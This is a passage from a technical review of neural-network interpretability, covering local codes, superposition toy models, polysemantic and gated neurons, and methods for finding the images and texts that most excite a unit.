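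Vankov and Bowers tested a different explanation, that local codes help when similar inputs need unrelated outputs. Such codes would prevent confusion by keeping the hidden patterns far apart. Earlier evidence was mixed. Hinton and colleagues had trained a network with 20 hidden units to link 20 words to arbitrary meanings, and removing one unit slightly increased the errors on several words instead of making the network lose one word. István Berkeley reported in 1995 that a network trained on logic problems had a hidden unit for the word "OR".

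In their first simulation, Vankov and Bowers paired random inputs with random outputs. They varied the density of the inputs, the size of the hidden layer and the number of pairs, and trained ten networks under each of 36 conditions. No hidden unit separated one input from all the others by even 0.3. They also trained networks on 50 classes of ten inputs each, and no unit separated one class from all the others by that much, whether or not the inputs in a class resembled one another.

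Local units appeared only with photographs of faces. Vankov and Bowers used ten small black-and-white pictures of each of 40 people. None of the 500 hidden units was local when each picture had its own output, but an average of six were selective for one person when all ten pictures of a person shared an output. The researchers say they do not know why faces produced local units and artificial classes did not.

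### How strict the definitions are

These studies all use the localist test, but they differ in how large the gap between the two groups must be.

| Study | Minimum gap | Local units found |
|---|---|---|
| Bowers and colleagues | 0.5, also reported at 0.1 | 14 of 200, or 33 at the lower threshold, in one of four conditions |
| Vankov and Bowers | 0.5, also checked at 0.3 | About 6 of 500 for faces, otherwise none |
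| Gale and colleagues | 0.05 | Usually 0–10% of the hidden layer |

Suppose a unit's activation is between 0.46 and 0.60 for one class and between 0.10 and 0.40 for everything else. The gap of 0.06 is large enough for the unit to count as a local code in the 2018 survey, but not in the other studies. A threshold of 0.43 identifies the class perfectly, so the unit passes Thorpe's test that its activity should be interpretable on its own. But it is moderately active for many other inputs, and a little noise would make the two ranges overlap.

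The difference in thresholds may explain part of the conflict between the studies. The 2018 survey shows two examples of local units, one with a gap of 0.12 and one that works in reverse with a gap of 0.2, and Vankov and Bowers would not have counted either. Their artificial classes also lacked a block of bits shared by every member, which the survey found to be crucial.

Martin's experiments with handwritten digits also suggest that shared features are important. As a cue, he added four bright pixels to every image of a given digit, in a position unique to that digit. The average informedness of the hidden units rose from 0.52 without cues to 0.60 when five of the ten digits had them, but was only 0.55 when all ten did. Only 12 of 30,231 units separated a digit perfectly, and in each case the digit had a cue. Selectivity fell when he mixed different digits into arbitrary classes, although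 the argument about arbitrary mappings predicts that it should rise.

A shared feature is therefore a better-supported explanation for local codes than arbitrary mappings or the superposition catastrophe. It also makes a unit's label less certain. A unit that responds to the four added pixels separates one digit from the others perfectly without having learned that digit's shape. The six face units could likewise be responding to a person's face, or to a hairstyle or background common to all ten pictures.

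### From small networks to large ones

Vankov and Bowers thought that deep image networks already confirmed their results. They described an easily interpretable preferred image as a localist code, and cited the face unit that Le and colleagues found in Google's network. This standard is much weaker than the one they applied to their own networks. The face unit would have failed the stricter standard because it made many errors.

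The 2018 survey suggested, more cautiously, that local codes might appear in the middle and higher layers of deep networks, but not in the early layers, where classes have few features in common, or in the last hidden layer, next to the local output code. The same group later searched AlexNet's hidden layers and found no localist units, but this test, with more than 700,000 photographs, was much harder than the one with 500 artificial inputs. Natural categories also rarely have a feature that appears in all of their photographs and in no others.

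Garagnani draws a stronger conclusion, arguing that large networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method, generally cannot represent two separately learned things at once without blending them. Vanegdom, Nikolaev and Garagnani make the same claim about feed-forward networks in *Standard feedforward neural nets cannot support cognitive superposition*. Garagnani rightly notes that the 2014 networks and Martin's were trained to hold several items at once. The 2015 network came closer to meeting his standard, because it recalled lists of new words, although it had been trained on their letters. But part of his explanation is that gradient descent prevents any unit from becoming fully selective, which the few local units in the Bristol networks contradict.

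His own alternative is a network with six areas of 625 excitatory cells each and a learning rule modelled on the brain. It learned 12 patterns as groups of cells that overlapped by less than 5% on average. In his demonstration, two groups were active together without merging, although one faded when its input stopped. Page would accept such a group as a localist "unit", because his definition allows a unit to be an assembly of cells. A single cell in the group would look highly selective, but the network would not depend on that cell alone. Avoiding the superposition catastrophe in this way requires little overlap between groups, but it doesn't require a single cell for each item.

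The Bristol memory network had to represent an entire list in the activations of 200 units. A transformer has a separate vector for every token, so two words in a list do not have to share the same activations. This removes much of the pressure that Bowers and colleagues thought would produce local codes. Some of it remains within each vector, which may have to represent a word's meaning, its grammatical role and information about it from the surrounding text at the same time.

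## Theory and toy models of superposition

If a layer has to represent more features than it has units, not every feature can have its own unit. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, trained very small networks to study this case. Because they had invented the features, they could read from the weights which ones shared a unit. The networks often stored more features than they had dimensions, which is superposition in the newer sense, and many units became polysemantic. Superposition could therefore explain why unrelated things excite the same neuron in a large network, but so could several other mechanisms.

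### Compressing features into fewer dimensions

The input to the toy model is a list x of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list into m hidden numbers, where m is smaller than n. The model then tries to restore the list with the same matrix, transposed, and a bias b:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

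ReLU is the rectifier. Each column Wᵢ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature i in the hidden layer. Training minimises the squared error, in which each feature counts in proportion to its importance Iᵢ:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Without the rectifier, superposition never pays. The best such a model can do is keep the m most important features and lose the others, however sparse they are. With the rectifier, the solution depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues give the example of five features of different importance and two hidden dimensions:

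| How often each feature is zero | What the trained model stores |
|---|---|
| Never | The two most important features, at right angles |
| 80% of the time | The four most important, as two pairs of opposite directions |
| 90% of the time | All five, arranged as a pentagon |

An example with two features in one dimension shows why sparsity matters. It comes from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026). Each feature is on (1) with probability p and off (0) otherwise, independently of the other. The hidden number is the first feature minus the second, so 1 means only the first is on and −1 means only the second is on. The code fails only when both are on, because they cancel out and the model outputs 0 for both. This happens with probability p² and gives an error of 1 for each feature, so the expected error is 2p². A model that stores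 only the first feature and always outputs 0 for the second has an expected error of p. If p is 0.1, sharing the dimension reduces the error from 0.1 to 0.02.

Sharing gives a lower error whenever p is below a half. The rival model could do slightly better by always outputting the second feature's average, in which case sharing gives a lower error only if p is below a third. In both cases, sharing works better for rare features because they are seldom active together. The rectifier is essential because a linear readout can account for at most half of each feature's variance, no matter how rare the features are.

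### Three features in two dimensions

Trained toy models sometimes place three features at 120 degrees to one another. The columns of W are then (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and the product of any two of them is −0.5. With a bias of zero, the first output is

x′₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃)

and the other two follow the same pattern.

| Features (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Before the rectifier | Output |
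|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The model recovers a single active feature exactly, because the rectifier removes the negative interference. It recovers two equally active features at half strength, and if one is less than half as strong as the other, the model outputs zero for the weaker one. When all three are equally active, the hidden layer is in the same state as when none is, so Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder could tell the two cases apart. If each feature is independently active 5% of the time, an active feature coincides with at least one other in about 10% of cases, rising to 75% if each is active half the time.

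The hidden units' preferred stimuli would reveal little of this. The first hidden unit computes x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃, so feature 1 alone excites it most, and a researcher would take it for a pure detector of that feature. But the unit also helps encode features 2 and 3, each of which contributes −0.5 to its value. Rotating all three directions by 60 degrees changes the unit's sum to 0.5x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃, and its preferred stimulus becomes features 1 and 3 together. The network's outputs stay the same because they depend only on the angles between the directions. This hidden layer has no nonlinearity of its own and therefore no privileged basis, so a unit's preferred stimulus depends on the arbitrary orientation of the axes.

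In the pentagon, even the output units have misleading preferred stimuli. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so each feature adds about 0.31 of its strength to its neighbours' outputs and subtracts about 0.81 from the other two. Feature 1 alone gives its output unit a value of 1, while features 1, 2 and 5 together give it 1.62. A search for the unit's preferred stimulus would find that combination, although the unit was trained to output only feature 1. The trained models have a slightly negative bias, which removes some of this interference, and longer vectors to compensate. These change the values, but the search still finds the same combination.

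An adversary can use the same weakness to fool a network with small changes to its input. Elhage and colleagues altered the toy model's inputs by up to a tenth of their average size and found that the damage these changes could cause more than tripled as superposition formed. They hesitate to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in real networks, since there are other good explanations.

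### Which features end up together

When one hidden dimension has to serve two features, the trained model ignores one of them, stores both in opposite directions, or gives the dimension to the other. Small changes in sparsity or importance can make it jump from one solution to another. To describe how much room each feature gets in a larger model, Elhage and colleagues define its dimensionality as

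Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length one. The sum measures how much all the features, including the feature itself, overlap with its direction. In the triangle, it is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25, so each feature gets two thirds of a dimension. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and one of an opposite pair scores a half. In a model with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, the features settled at a few such fractions, with opposite pairs common over a wide range of sparsity. The researchers suspect that this neat geometry is partly peculiar to their model.

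Their experiments with related features are more useful for interpreting neurons. If two features tend to occur together, the model tends to store them at right angles. With less room, it places them close together, and with even less, it merges them into one. Features that rarely occur together tend to interfere, usually by pointing in opposite directions. A neuron shared through superposition should therefore often respond to features that seldom appear in the same input. An image synthesised to excite it may blend them in a way that never occurred in the training data.

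An exception can occur when features are both important and often active. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved the case of two features and one dimension, without the bias. He found that the best solution can be to give two such features nearly the same direction, even though they are independent. The hidden unit's value is then roughly their sum, so the model cannot distinguish them. Other commentators, including some at Redwood Research and OpenAI, replicated the main results. Redwood also found that the boundaries between the solutions look quite different with other activation functions.

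### Neurons with a main feature and a secondary one

Elhage and colleagues added a rectifier to the hidden layer so that its units would be neurons in the sense used for image networks and transformer MLPs. This change favored solutions in which features line up with single units. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron stored one feature when the features were dense, and the neurons became polysemantic as the features grew sparser. A single network could contain both kinds of neuron. For each level of sparsity, the researchers trained 1,000 networks and showed the best one, so an ordinary training run may give a less tidy result.

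This model does not benefit from its hidden rectifier and bypasses it where possible. The researchers therefore switched to a task that requires one, computing the absolute value of each feature. If features don't share neurons, each feature needs two, one for positive values and one for negative values. They trained networks with 100 features and only 40 neurons. When the features were dense, each neuron responded to a single feature. When they were sparse enough, the network computed absolute values for more features by sharing neurons among them. At intermediate levels of sparsity, the neurons for the most important features tended to respond to only one feature, while others responded to many.

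Many of the shared neurons had one feature with a large weight and others with smaller weights. In one arrangement, a neuron receives the first feature with a weight of 2 and the second with a weight of −½, and passes its activation to the two outputs with weights of ½ and 2. Each feature reaches its own output at full strength. The second feature leaks into the first output at a quarter of its strength, but the first leaks into the second output at four times its strength. Another neuron suppresses the second output when the first feature is active, and the final rectifier removes what is left.

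Elhage and colleagues note that such a neuron's strongest activations would nearly all come from its main feature, while its weaker ones would be much more mixed. They saw the same pattern in earlier work on language models, where many neurons look interpretable from their strongest activations but not from their weaker ones.

A constructed example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a neuron computes A + 0.8B, where A and B are the strengths of two features that never occur in the same input. Feature A occurs in 1% of inputs and feature B in 5%, and the strength of each, when present, is uniform between 0 and 1. A million inputs then contain 10,000 with A and 50,000 with B.

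| Activation | Inputs with A | Inputs with B | Share with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 2,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Above 0.5 | 5,000 | 18,750 | 79% |
| Above 0 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 83% |

The top 100 inputs, and even the top 2,000, are all A, so anyone who looks only at them will call the neuron an A detector. But when the neuron is active, B is usually present. The selectivity measures also conflict. For A, precision on the top inputs is perfect, and recall at perfect precision is 20%, more than double the best value that Gale and colleagues found in AlexNet's hidden layers. But class-conditional mean selectivity is higher for B (0.97) than for A (0.92).

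Synthesis gives a third answer, a blend of A and B that never occurs in the data, because the activation is highest, at 1.8, when both features are at full strength. The blend at least shows that B matters, which the top examples don't show. Sampling the whole range of activations, as *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* does, would show that the neuron usually responds to B alone.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

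A layer in superposition represents more features than it has neurons, so some of its neurons must be polysemantic, but polysemantic neurons do not by themselves imply superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), accordingly lists polysemanticity among the field's basic concepts and superposition among its hypotheses.

The simplest alternative is a rotation. Suppose two neurons represent two features, one each. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron depend on both features, and one of the neurons now responds most to the two features together. The directions are still at right angles, so a linear readout can separate the features without interference, and rotating the directions back restores one neuron per feature. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the angles between feature directions, which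 a rotation does not change, rather than by neurons' responses. They also require that some decoder can recover the features to a stated accuracy.

The distinction also clears up an ambiguity in the word "distributed". Elhage and colleagues borrow an example with 16 items, made up of four shapes in four colours. A local code has one neuron for each item. One distributed code has four neurons for shape and four for colour, so a red triangle activates two neurons. Another numbers the items in binary and needs only four neurons, each active for half of the items. The shape and colour code represents independent properties of the items and doesn't involve superposition. The binary code fits 16 items into four neurons, which is superposition only if the items themselves count as the features. By this account, a code can be fully distributed, with every neuron helping to represent every input,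 without any superposition.

A network may also represent something in a form that does not fit the toy model, in which each feature is a single direction and its strength is the distance along that direction. Shi and colleagues cite evidence from language models that some quantities lie along curves and that some concepts take up several dimensions. A neuron that covers one stretch of such a curve could look like an odd mixture. A neuron may also look like a mixture because the researcher fails to recognise the one thing it responds to. A neuron that estimates how slippery a surface is would respond to ice, soap and wet leaves, and someone who had never thought of slipperiness would call it polysemantic. The unit that Nguyen and colleagues proposed to label "something underwater" may be such a case.

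Features can also come to share a neuron by chance, which Lecomte and colleagues (2024) call incidental polysemanticity. Shi and colleagues describe their work on networks with at least as many neurons as features, where every feature could have its own neuron. The weights start at random values, so two features may start with the same strongest neuron. Training strengthens whatever lead a neuron has, and if it also rewards sparse activity, it can make the sharing persist. As a rough illustration, if 100 features each settled on one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs of features would share a neuron, although at least 900 neurons would have no feature. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) mentions noise in the activations as another cause.

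Sharing neurons between features is useful when a network lacks space, but sharing that arises by chance has no such benefit, so a different starting point or training method could remove it without reducing accuracy. In another comment on the 2022 paper, Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer reported a way to initialise and train toy models so that they become monosemantic, and said that in some limits this may have no drawback. Elhage and colleagues had found that penalising hidden activity removes superposition from their toy models but raises the error. A similar penalty preserves shared neurons in the incidental case, so its effect depends on the model.

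If polysemanticity came mostly from accidents of initialisation, different networks should mix different features. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of features that are unrelated in meaning but interfere with each other in two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. They designed interventions from the pairs that both models shared, and these also shifted the outputs of much larger models, including Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, in predictable ways. They conclude that the interference is not purely random. This fits the toy model, in which the statistics of the data influence which features share a direction. But because they selected interference that two models shared, the transfer does not show what proportion of all interference is common across networks.

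Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. Superposition could plausibly explain much of it, since language has far more rare topics than a layer has neurons, but a list of unrelated top examples cannot confirm that.

### The same word with two meanings

In language models, some apparent mixing of concepts comes from ambiguous words. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about money and in texts about rivers may seem to combine two unrelated concepts when it is only responding to the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured this effect with 407 ambiguous words in nine transformers, from BERT (110 million parameters) to LLaMA-2-70B. They compared how similarly MLP neurons responded to target words in pairs of sentences. Each pair contained the same word with the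 same meaning, the same word with different meanings, two synonyms, or two unrelated words.

The overlap was largest for the same word with the same meaning and smallest for unrelated words. The other two conditions fell in between, and in all nine models a shared word with different meanings produced more overlap than a shared meaning in different words. For LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the shared word and 0.076 for the shared meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa divide this difference by the range between the largest and smallest overlap. In GPT-2, the resulting ratio falls from 0.74 in the early layers to 0.29 in the late ones, as one would expect if the network gradually disambiguates the word.

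The researchers applied a standard polysemanticity score to their sentences. Among pairs of inputs that activated the same flagged neuron, about 57% shared a word. This figure does not apply to text in general, because the dataset consists of ambiguous words. After the score was corrected for word detectors, only 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one layer of GPT-2, and 10.4% on average over all layers, no longer counted as polysemantic. The researchers call this a cautious lower bound, since they corrected only for the 50 strongest detectors of each word. On present evidence, shared words inflate the amount of overlap considerably but account for only a small minority of polysemantic neurons. The newest models tested date from 2023.

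Plaut and McClelland argued that whether a code is local depends on what one counts as a thing. Whether a neuron is polysemantic depends on the same choice. A neuron that responds only to the word "bank" is local for words but mixed for meanings. Ait Hou and Hwa call a neuron "sense-blind" if it responds about equally to both meanings of a word. The label does not show that the neuron responds only to that word, since a neuron that also responded to hundreds of others would qualify.

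### How many features a layer can hold

In a space of m dimensions, only m directions can be at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with m. A layer could therefore in principle hold far more features than it has neurons. Reading the features back is harder when several are active at once, because their small overlaps add up. The number of neurons this requires depends on the decoder, the procedure that recovers the features. In the results that Shi and colleagues collect, d is the number of possible features and k is the largest number active at the same time.

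| Decoder | Width needed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed linear map | Roughly k², times logarithmic factors | Small error on every allowed input |
| Linear map followed by a rectifier or similar | No general figure | Depends on the nonlinearity and on how features are distributed |
| Search for the sparsest explanation | Roughly k log(d/k) | Exact recovery, if the directions are suitable |
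| Any procedure at all | No general figure | Impossible for inputs that give the same hidden state |

The widths in the first and third rows grow at very different rates as k rises. Going from 10 active features to 20 roughly quadruples the width for a linear map but only about doubles it for a sparse search. With a million possible features and 10 active, the two expressions come to about 1,400 and 115. These figures use natural logarithms and set the unknown constants to one, so only the contrast between them is meaningful. The next layer's weights apply a linear map before its nonlinearity, whereas a sparse search takes many steps of calculation. An outside analyst may therefore be able to recover features that the next layer cannot read in one step, and a linear test that fails to find a feature does not prove that it is absent.

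Both expressions allow exponentially many features only if k, the number active at once, stays fixed. In the toy model, each new feature is active as often as the others, so adding features raises k. Elhage and colleagues show that the number of recoverable features then grows only in proportion to the width, though the factor is larger for sparser features. Their bound is about 22 features per dimension if each feature is active 1% of the time and about 145 if each is active 0.1% of the time, in both cases multiplied by an unknown constant.

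Storing features also takes much less width than computing new ones. According to Shi and colleagues, Micah Adler and Nir Shavit (2024) studied networks that compute many new features of the form "both of these two inputs are present". If only a few features are active at once, storing d′ such features takes a width proportional to log d′. But a network design of fixed depth and precision needs a width of at least about √(d′ log d′) if it can be set to compute any list of d′ such features. A layer of width m could therefore store exponentially many features but compute only about m²/log m. This limit applies to designs that must be able to compute any such list, and a particular useful function may need less width.

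These results show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. In a 2026 experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, which Shi and colleagues also describe, whether features shared neurons depended on how training scored mistakes, with the task and the number of neurons held fixed. A network with 50 neurons had to apply a rectifier separately to each of 100 features. With the usual squared error, it handled half of the features and dropped the rest, as it would have if each neuron had served one feature. When the researchers raised the error to the fourth power, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, the network spread each feature over five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features.

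### Co-activation and local codes

In the Bristol experiments, Bowers and colleagues found units for single letters only when a network had to hold several words at once. The toy model seems to fit this result, because features interfere harmfully only when they are active together. Elhage and colleagues argue more generally that a network that represents one item at a time can tolerate extreme superposition, while one that may have to represent all its items at once can avoid interference by using no superposition. Applying this argument to the letter units is an inference that goes beyond either group's results.

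The inference is weaker than it looks, because a network can avoid superposition without a local code. Features at right angles do not interfere, whether each has its own unit or all are spread over the layer. Co-activation therefore favors separating the directions, but something else, such as a rectifier on the hidden layer, must align them with single units. This could also explain Martin's failure to replicate the effect, since greater pressure from the superposition catastrophe may have separated the letters' directions without giving any letter its own unit.

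The two lines of work also penalise different mistakes. In Rosenblatt's two scenes, the difficulty is knowing which shape goes with which position. Elhage and colleagues leave this problem aside and treat such a scene as four features that occur together. A toy model with those features could restore all four perfectly and score no error, yet be unable to tell the two scenes apart. A local code for combinations of shape and position does distinguish them, but the toy model's task does not require this.

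It is unclear whether the Bristol network had too few hidden units to represent the letters without superposition. Its 200 hidden units were more than enough for 30 letters, but it also had to recall the order of the words, and 30 letters in each of nine list positions make 270 features. A direct test would measure the angles between the letters' directions as the lists get longer. If the angles approach 90 degrees while the number of selective units stays the same, co-activation reduces superposition without making the code local.

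## Reading transformer neurons from the text and images that excite them

In the toy models, a rectifier on the hidden layer encouraged features to line up with single units. A transformer has such nonlinearities in some places but not in others, so the preferred stimulus of a single activation may describe a real unit or only an arbitrary axis. The input is also usually text, which cannot be changed in small steps as an image can. And in most current language models, a neuron can affect the output in two opposite ways, each with its own preferred stimulus.

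### Where the axes matter

Researchers call the vector that represents each token the residual stream, because every attention step and every MLP adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it. Later steps take weighted sums of the vector's entries. Suppose the vector is (3, 4) and the next layer's weights are (1, 0), which gives 3. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3) and (0, 1), and the weighted sum is still 3. Rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting all the weights connected to it would likewise leave the network's outputs unchanged, apart from some details of normalisation, but it would change which texts activate each entry most. The residual stream therefore has no privileged basis in principle, although common training methods adjust each weight separately, which can make some axes stand out.

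Inside an MLP, rotating the neurons' input sums before the rectifier and rotating back afterwards does change the result. If two neurons have the sums 1 and −1, a rectifier turns them into 1 and 0. If the sums are first rotated by 45 degrees, they become about 1.41 and 0, which the rectifier leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. This makes an MLP neuron a better candidate for a local code than an entry of the residual stream, though it does not guarantee that training aligns features with neurons.

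In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) presented 500 simple drawings of coloured shapes to CLIP's image encoder and recorded 24,576 units. For each unit, they counted the shapes, colours and positions in the 30 drawings that activated it most. One unit preferred circles, squares and the colour pink, and the researchers took such units as proof of superposition. However, they recorded the output of each MLP's second matrix, which goes into the residual stream without a nonlinearity. A unit there could respond to both circles and squares even if the two shapes had directions at right angles, because the axes are arbitrary. The researchers also found that pairs of features sharing more units were harder to separate in CLIP's output, but they describe this correlation as weak.

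### Gated neurons have two preferred stimuli

The MLPs of most recent language models use gated neurons. As Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, explain, each such neuron has two sets of weights on the input side. The gate weights produce a number g, the input weights produce a number u, and the activation is

a = σ(g) · u, with σ(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

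The function σ, called Swish, is a smooth version of the rectifier that dips below zero for negative g, to a minimum of about −0.28. The MLP then adds the neuron's output vector, scaled by a, to the residual stream.

| g | u | Activation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 | Adds the output vector strongly |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | Subtracts the output vector strongly |
| −1 | 2 | −0.5 | Subtracts it weakly |
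| −1 | −2 | 0.5 | Adds it weakly |

Both preferred stimuli must make g strongly positive to open the gate. One also makes u strongly positive and the other makes u strongly negative, so they have opposite effects on the output without being opposites of each other.

Gerstner and Schütze also point out that reversing the signs of a neuron's input and output weights together doesn't change the vector that the neuron adds, because the two reversals cancel out. But it turns the neuron's most positive activations into its most negative ones. Researchers who collect only the highest positive activations therefore see only one of the neuron's two preferred stimuli, and which one they see depends on the sign that training happened to produce.

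The inputs that excite a neuron also don't determine its effect. Two neurons with identical gate and input weights have the same preferred texts, but one may add the direction for the word "review" to the residual stream while the other removes it. Gerstner and Schütze compared the input and output weights of neurons in 12 language models. In all 12, neurons that strengthen the direction they detect dominate the early-middle layers, while later layers tend more towards neurons that weaken it.

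In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) studied all four sign combinations of a neuron's gate value g and input value u. They ran the open model OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens and kept the 16 texts with the strongest activations for each combination. One neuron in the last layer has an output vector that points towards "again", while its gate and input weights both point away from that word. For this neuron, g was positive and u negative in 67.7% of cases. The researchers had expected g and u to share a sign most of the time, which would make the activation positive.

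The neuron's highest activations, up to 3.48, showed no obvious pattern. The top two came at "door" and at the end of "volcanoes". Its most negative activations, down to −5.12, usually came before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The clearest pattern appeared when g and u were both negative, which happened in 17% of cases. In those cases, the next word was often "again", for example after "once", and the neuron made "again" more likely. These activations never exceeded 1.58, so a list of the highest and lowest activations would have missed them. The researchers picked this neuron as an illustration, so it does not show how often the clearest pattern lies outside the extremes.

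### A token in a passage

A neuron's activation may depend more on the passage leading up to its preferred token than on the token itself, because attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, tested this on texts that strongly activated three neurons in the language model Pythia-12B. They replaced each token with 32 alternatives, one at a time, and measured how far the activation fell. The neuron in layer 2 depended mostly on tokens near the end of the text, while the neurons in layers 12 and 17 also depended on earlier words.

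Some neurons respond to a whole type of text. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) labels one as responding to news reporting, with associated words such as "according", "officials" and "Reuters", and another as responding to constitutional law. The label for a third covers both software and game configuration, because its words include "install", "server" and "spawn". The paper notes beside this label that it allows a hybrid topic, but a stricter reader could call the neuron polysemantic.

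### Searching for the text that excites a neuron

Gradient ascent works on images because pixel brightness can change in small steps, but it can't be applied directly to tokens, which are discrete. A program can instead smoothly adjust the vector that the network uses to represent each token, though the result usually lies between the vectors of real tokens.

Rounding an optimized vector to the nearest token may eliminate the unit's response. Suppose a language has only two words, and a unit responds only to a blend of their vectors, like the earlier unit that needs both a cat and a car. A smooth search finds the blend, but the unit's response to either word alone is zero. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2018 attempt with the language model BERT that ran into this problem.

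Their own method searches among real tokens. It maximises the activation minus a penalty for unnatural text:

a(t) − λC(t)

Here C(t) measures how poorly a language model predicts each token of the text t from the tokens before it, on average. A sum of this form also appears in the search for images, with a different penalty. The search works as follows:

1. Start with eight random texts of 12 tokens, and use eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10.
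2. Use the gradient to estimate how replacing each token with every other token in the vocabulary would change the score, and keep the 512 most promising replacements for each position.
3. Make 32 variants of each text by swapping one token at random for one of these.
4. Run the model on all 256 variants and keep the best one for each λ.
5. Repeat 300 times, restarting from a single text every 30 rounds to escape local peaks.

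The gradient only narrows the choice of token swaps. It accurately estimates the effect of small changes, but swapping a token is a large change, so the program has to run the model to measure each swap's effect. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁵⁶ possible 12-token texts, and the search tries about 77,000 of them.

Thompson and colleagues studied one neuron in layer 10 that responds to "example", "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple", which would be hard to find in a dataset. Combinations such as "ie example, if" excite it strongly, so the researchers infer that it adds up evidence from several phrases. Similarly, the search finds a blend of cat and car for the unit that adds its responses to the two.

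Sixty searches from different starting texts ended with highest activations between 2.4 and 10.2, so a single search can easily miss the peak. Activations above 5 almost always involved phrases about examples, but many other kinds of text reached up to 5. The preferred text is therefore a guide only to the top of the neuron's range, as with the constructed neuron that responds to two features at different strengths. Another neuron, in layer 3, was mixed even at the top of its range, where it responded to words for components such as "module", to numbered list items and to "depending".

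Thompson and colleagues compared the synthesised texts for the "example" neuron with the 64 strongest examples from 500 million tokens of ordinary text. At an equal level of naturalness, the synthesised texts produced activations 1 to 1.5 units higher. But when they maximised random directions in the residual stream and limited the search to fairly natural text, a scan of 100 million ordinary tokens did slightly better than synthesis. Synthesis is most useful for finding unusual inputs, such as misspellings and odd combinations. It is less informative about what the neuron does in normal text, and they warn that the strongest texts can be misleading about a neuron's typical behaviour.

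### Pictures for vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Because pixel values vary continuously, the gradient methods used on convolutional networks apply in principle. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, found that these methods produced clear pictures for MLP neurons but hard-to-interpret ones for the numbers that attention uses to compare patches. This fits the argument about axes, because attention compares patches through products that a rotation leaves unchanged. The pictures progressed from abstract patterns in early layers to recognisable objects in later ones, much as in convolutional networks. In vision transformers trained with text, such as CLIP, the researchers saw neurons that seemed to respond to a concept instead of a particular visual form.

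These are again judgements about the images that excite a neuron most strongly. MACO and *VITAL* later made such pictures clearer, but when Zhou and colleagues sampled images for random neurons in DINOv3, most of the neurons failed their test for a shared concept.

*LINE* (2026) replaces the picture with words, which a language model proposes and revises. It reports an AUC for each description, which is the probability that an image of the described thing activates the unit more than a control image does, so chance is 0.5. For one unit, the best description was "cocker spaniel", with an AUC of 0.99. The second best was "hummingbird", which activated the unit about two thirds as strongly, and the summary was "small animals". A description can therefore have a nearly perfect AUC even if the unit also responds strongly to something else, because the AUC shows only that the described thing excites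 the unit more than most control images do.

### How many patterns a language neuron responds to

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021) had people read the 25 text openings that most activated each of 160 neurons in a 16-layer language model. The readers looked for patterns that recurred in at least three openings, and they identified an average of 3.6 per neuron, according to the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. The patterns were mostly about wording in the lower layers, such as texts ending in the same word, and more often about meaning in the upper layers.

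The average of 3.6 can count related patterns separately. For example, a text can end in "press" and also be about journalism, and both patterns would count. But the average also omits a neuron's weaker responses, because it comes only from the strongest activations.

The texts that most excite a neuron also depend on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neuron's top sentences could suggest one simple concept in one collection of text and a different concept in another. They attribute this partly to the shape of BERT's space of activations and partly to the limited range of English in any one collection. A neuron that responds to legal language and, less strongly, to recipes would look like a law detector in a general collection and like a recipe detector in a set of cookbooks. The finding, which required no synthesised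 text, undermines the common inference that a neuron represents a topic because all its top texts share that topic.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, reversed the procedure by starting from more than 100 features, such as whether a text is in French. They trained simple classifiers to predict each feature from the activations of only k neurons. If the best single neuron predicts a feature as well as a large group does, the feature is at least readable from one unit, whereas a steady rise in accuracy as k grows shows that the information is spread over many.

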